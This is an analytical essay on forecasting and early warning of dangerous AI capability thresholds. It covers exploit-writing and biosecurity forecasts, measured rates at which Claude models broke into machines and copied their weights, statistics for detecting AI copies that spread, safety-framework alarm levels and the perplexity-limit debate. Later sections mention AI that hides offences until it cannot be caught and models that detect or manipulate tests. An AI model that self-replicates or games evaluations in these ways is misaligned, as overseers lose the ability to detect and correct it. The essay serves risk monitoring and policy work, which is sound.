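The forecasts haven't yet been proved wrong. The study, finished in mid-2026, judged that AI had not reached the threshold, because nobody had publicly released a model of that level without strong safeguards. No single exploit that Anthropic had reported fully met the definition of "elite" either. One took full control of FreeBSD servers without any user action, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify. Expert teams with large computing budgets produced these exploits, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled people working alone.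 Still, the study couldn't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would be enough to cross the threshold.

Exploit prices are one way to check whether lone hackers have crossed the threshold of being able to write elite exploits. Brokers pay about $1 million to $7 million for one, and Halstead and Righetti argue that the price would quickly collapse if lone hackers could write them, because there are so many such hackers. But a steady price would not rule out that the threshold was crossed recently, since hackers might need months to learn what the new models can do.

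### Forecasts about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey with similar questions about biological risk, and some of the forecasts can already be checked. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

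Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached it by April 2025. Most forecasts were more than five years too late.

Safeguards greatly lowered the estimates. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models private and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

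In a follow-up, forecasters made the opposite mistake. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had mid-2025 AI models.

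| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI matches top virologists on the test | after 2030 for most respondents | by April 2025 |
| Novices who complete all three tasks with the internet alone | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices who complete all three tasks with AI as well | 27% | 5.2% |

The last two results represent five people who succeeded without AI and four who succeeded with it. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could plausibly be as high as 13%, but that is still less than half the forecast. Superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40%.

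AI thus passed a test sooner than forecasters expected but helped people in a laboratory less than they expected. The test measured capability, while the laboratory trial came closer to measuring an outcome. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to treat a capability's early arrival as proof that the harm will also come early.

Experts in the first survey thought an outbreak would be five times as likely if AI matched virologists, but this increase didn't appear in the follow-up. When Parry and colleagues asked about the risk of an outbreak in 2028, o3 had already matched the virologists. Yet respondents' median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts had given without that condition. The comparison is rough because the second survey used different people and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. But respondents may not have known about o3's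 result, or experts may no longer have thought that it mattered so much.

### Steps that come from the question

A three- or fivefold rise in estimated risk could come from a jump at a threshold or from a steady climb. A yes-or-no question can't show which, because it gives only two estimates to compare.

Parry and colleagues asked a question with more than two levels. Respondents imagined that a repeat of the trial found higher success rates among novices with AI, and estimated the risk of a large outbreak in each case:

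| Novices who succeed with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecast risk rises almost linearly with the success rate. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, yet someone who asked only about success rates of 5% and 50% would report that the risk more than quadrupled. Three data points can't rule out a jump between them. The median could also hide jumps that individual respondents expect at different success rates.

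The same applies to the GovAI threshold. Its authors put the chance that at least one lone professional hacker would attack in a given year, if all of them could, at 85%. Suppose that AI also does the rest of the work, that hackers decide independently, and that the ones who become able to attack are as willing as the others. If a share s of them can attack, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.15^s:

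| Share of lone hackers who can attack | Chance of an attack within a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 100% | 85% |

The risk is already considerable when 5% of these hackers are capable, and nothing in particular changes at 25%. Respondents estimated that there were 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so even 1% of them would be at least 100 people. Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class is equally capable, so they treat "a quarter of hackers can do it" as a one-in-four chance that all of them can. They write that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

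The multiples may also include more than the effect of exploit-writing. Respondents had to imagine that AI reached the threshold at the end of 2025, years before most of them expected it. AI would probably then be more advanced in other ways, and some respondents inferred that stronger groups would have improved too.

The surveys still show which abilities people consider dangerous and where they disagree. For example, the GovAI answers suggest that better evidence about the intentions of criminal gangs and states would narrow the range of risk estimates more than another opinion on lone hackers would. But the surveys can't show where a real threshold lies, because researchers chose the level they asked about in advance.

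The real threshold may even involve an ability other than writing elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that combine many weaker exploits and worms that rewrite themselves after release, and noted that these could become dangerous before AI can write elite exploits. Guan and colleagues built a worm that devises a new attack for each machine, which is close to the kind Halstead and Righetti left out.

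## How much warning a threshold allows

Even if forecasters knew exactly where a threshold lay, people would still have to notice that AI was getting close, agree on a response and carry it out. *Lead time* is the time between a recognisable warning and the crossing. What matters in practice is how much of it is left once people have responded:

usable warning = (threshold − alarm level) / speed of approach − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act).

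Suppose the danger begins at a test score of 100, the alarm level is 70, scores rise by 3 points a month and the whole response takes six months. The alarm comes ten months before the danger, so the response finishes with four months to spare. If scores rise by 6 points a month, the alarm comes only five months before, and the response finishes a month too late. Doubling the rate halves the lead time but removes the entire four-month margin, because the response still takes six months.

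### A worked case

Air and colleagues measured how often Claude models succeeded at breaking into a machine and installing a working AI model there. These success rates are among the few figures that allow this calculation. The threshold used here is a 50% success rate, chosen only for illustration because a success rate in a laboratory isn't a replication rate. Percentages can't keep rising in a straight line, so it helps to convert a success rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%.

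| Model | Successful runs | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | −2.83 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | −1.64 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | +1.42 |

Between May and November, the log-odds rose by about 0.2 a month. At that rate, they would have taken about eight months to rise the remaining 1.64 to the threshold, or nine months if calculated from the rounded percentages. They crossed it within three months because they rose five times as fast after November as before.

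Suppose defenders need two weeks to run the tests, a month to agree on a plan and four months to carry it out. The November forecast would have left them almost three months to spare. In fact they would have finished two and a half months late.

The same straight line predicts a success rate of 26% for February, but the samples are small, so the 95% range is wide, roughly 7% to 61%. The actual rate of 81% is well above that range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the miss. But the line runs through three models, each with its own training, so it doesn't trace the steady improvement of one system, and nobody outside Anthropic could test a Claude model from halfway between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

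An alarm level therefore has to be further below the threshold than the gain from a single release:

| Alarm level | First Claude model to reach it | Warning before Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Opus 4 | 9 months |
| 10% | Opus 4.5 | 3 months |
| 20% | Opus 4.6 | none |

A very low alarm level is hard to use, because a model with a true success rate of 5% has about a one-in-six chance of failing all 36 runs. The success rate of OpenAI's models jumped straight from zero to 33%, so no alarm based on complete successes would have helped. Alarms on single steps work better. For the Claude models, an alarm set to sound when half of all runs copied the weights would have sounded in November.

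Nobody actually got this warning, because Air and colleagues published their results in May 2026, three months after Opus 4.6 came out. The results were more useful as a warning about open-weight models. They treat the closed models as an upper bound on what open-weight models will achieve as they catch up. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, an open-weight model could have matched Opus 4.6 between June and September, one to four months after publication.

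### Time after the crossing

Defenders still have some time after a threshold is crossed, because a growing population of copies starts small. A thousand copies become a million in ten doublings, which takes 30 days if each doubling takes three. Defenders who need two months to respond would have to notice the first copy to keep the population near a million. Noticing it at 100 copies instead of 1,000 gains them only ten days.

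Defenders have more time if R, the replication rate, passes one slowly. Suppose each generation lasts a day and better hacking raises R by 0.01 a month. After R passes one, the population takes almost seven months to grow a thousandfold, then less than three months to do so again. But if one new model raises R from 0.9 to 1.5, the first thousandfold growth takes 17 days. With hysteresis, defenders also need a larger response the longer they wait.

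### Statistical signs that a threshold is near

Some systems behave differently as they approach a threshold, so people may get a warning without knowing where the threshold is. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed this idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), with examples from ecosystems and the climate. Near many tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A disturbance that fades at rate λ lasts for about 1/λ, and λ falls to zero at the threshold. As λ falls, new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the system fluctuates more widely and each measurement looks more like the one before.

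Epidemiologists have applied this to diseases that are close to spreading freely, as O'Regan and Drake did in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators of elimination* (2013). The same mathematics applies to copies of an AI system. Suppose new outbreaks start at random at a steady rate and every one eventually dies out because R is below one:

| R | Average copies per outbreak | Generations for a surge to halve | Variance in running copies, divided by the mean |
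|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 50 |

Outbreak size is the easiest of these to use, because R is roughly one minus the ratio of outbreaks to total copies. Twenty outbreaks totaling 200 copies suggest an R of 0.9. In 2003, Jansen and colleagues used this method to study measles in Britain, where fewer parents were vaccinating their children, and found that outbreaks were getting larger and R was moving toward one.

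The method needs data on many outbreaks. With 20 outbreaks and a true R of 0.9, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.13, which is too wide to rule out that R has already passed one. With 100 outbreaks, the margin is about 0.06. If spread is as uneven as it was for SARS, the same precision requires six to seven times as many outbreaks.

Fast change is also a problem. At R = 0.99, a surge takes 69 generations to halve. If a generation lasts a week, that is 16 months, during which AI companies would release several new models. If a generation lasts an hour, it is about three days, so defenders could see the slowdown. But a population with such short generations would also grow very quickly once R passed 1, leaving defenders little time to act.

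False alarms are common when few systems are near a threshold. Suppose defenders monitor 100 networks, of which 10 are approaching one. A signal that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90 produces 26 alarms, and fewer than a third of them are correct. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) warns that researchers who test such signals only on systems known to have collapsed will overrate the signals.

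Some transitions give no warning. Hastings and Wysham showed in 2010 that ecological models can shift abruptly without the usual signals. A large enough shock can also push a system past a tipping point it was not drifting toward, as when a surge of missed incidents overwhelms a security team that had some spare capacity. A leaked exploit like EternalBlue could raise R from well below one to well above it in a day. An AI that behaves well until it is certain it can hide an offence would show no increase in small offences beforehand.

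For AI, defenders' queues are the best place to look for these signs. A team takes far longer to clear a backlog when it has little spare capacity, so recovery time after a surge shows how close the team is to its limit. Security teams and software maintainers already record when they receive and close each report. Companies could also plant harmless self-copying instructions among their own agents and count how many agents pass each one on. They could repeat this often enough to get a usable estimate of R.

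No such data exist for AI systems that copy their own weights, because there have been no known outbreaks. Researchers could collect some data by releasing these systems into isolated test networks where defenders try to remove them. They could also put decoy machines on the internet to measure how often AI agents try to break in, though the rate of attempts is only one of the factors in R.

### Alarm levels in safety frameworks

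AI companies' safety frameworks use alarm levels to start a response before a model becomes dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The policy also included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning the alarm was supposed to sound while a model would still need six times as much scaling to become dangerous.

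The formula gives a rough idea of how long such a buffer lasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, a ninefold gain in effective scale. At that pace a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would last about five. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its staff could test models more carefully. A model that passed the alarm level just after one evaluation could then go unnoticed for almost six months, which would leave about four months of the buffer at the slower pace and none at the faster one.

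In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on rough ones. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Smooth improvement helps a company predict the next model's score, but the prediction is useful only if the company knows which score is dangerous.

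In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. Nobody can measure a doubling until it has happened, so this criterion gives advance warning only if Anthropic predicts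 the doubling, which the policy allows for. Anthropic says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

It has also become harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic decided in February that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, it admitted that such judgements were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold, because part of the response starts as soon as tests can no longer rule out the danger.

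Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, so the rule doesn't limit how long Anthropic can take to detect the greater risks.

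Replication no longer appears among Anthropic's thresholds, and OpenAI no longer lets it hold up releases. METR doubts that replication would add much to the harm from rogue AI, which is a reason to give it less weight. But replication has a known critical value, R = 1, and researchers can test its steps separately, so it suits an alarm level better than most dangers do. Anthropic still studies it, as Zhou and Freeman's work shows, but no result now automatically triggers stricter safeguards. The company dropped the threshold the same month it released Opus 4.6, about ten weeks before Air and colleagues published that model's 81% success rate.

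Some of these frameworks are now legally binding. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of leading models to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and its logarithm is the pre-training loss. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process.

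Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If developers had agreed on a limit 0.05 below the current loss, they would have had 27 months before reaching it at the old rate but less than four at the new one. If they needed six months to agree on safeguards and check them, they would have had 21 months to spare at the old rate, but at the new rate they would have reached the limit more than two months before they finished.

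The new speed may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. On this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once, so the fall in loss is partly catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that the test data are limited.

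Other measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why two broad capability indices stayed on trend while perplexity did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, whereas perplexity measures prediction of one token at a time. The indices have changed speed before, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. A planner shouldn't assume the sevenfold speed is permanent, but a plan that works only at the old speed is risky.

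Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the sharing of data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

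| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit applied only to pre-training, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

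*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how developers could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so capability could leap if the limit were relaxed or a company broke it. A limit can therefore slow the approach to a threshold for a while and then speed it up. Larsen and colleagues still support the idea, because even a temporary slowdown gains time and developers could improve the rules later.

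Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is detached from tests of what a model can do, and this is the biggest weakness for warning purposes. The formula requires both the speed at which loss falls and the distance to the threshold. Developers can measure the speed but not the distance, because nobody knows which dangerous abilities appear at which loss.

Loss still gives a good early warning because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, but it is a poor limit by itself. Kaplan proposes tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers, but they are not easy to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting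 harder to measure.

Kaplan links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This changes the other part of the formula by reserving time for testing however fast capability is rising. According to Faisal, Anthropic also decided in late November to delay pre-training its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

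### Alarms that come late or fall silent

People outside AI companies usually learn about a new capability after its developers do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Anyone who measured only public models in early December was therefore missing up to four months of progress.

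The same article reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A warning threshold at that level would not have flagged them.

A model's own behaviour could also prevent a warning. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, running the test more often would not help.
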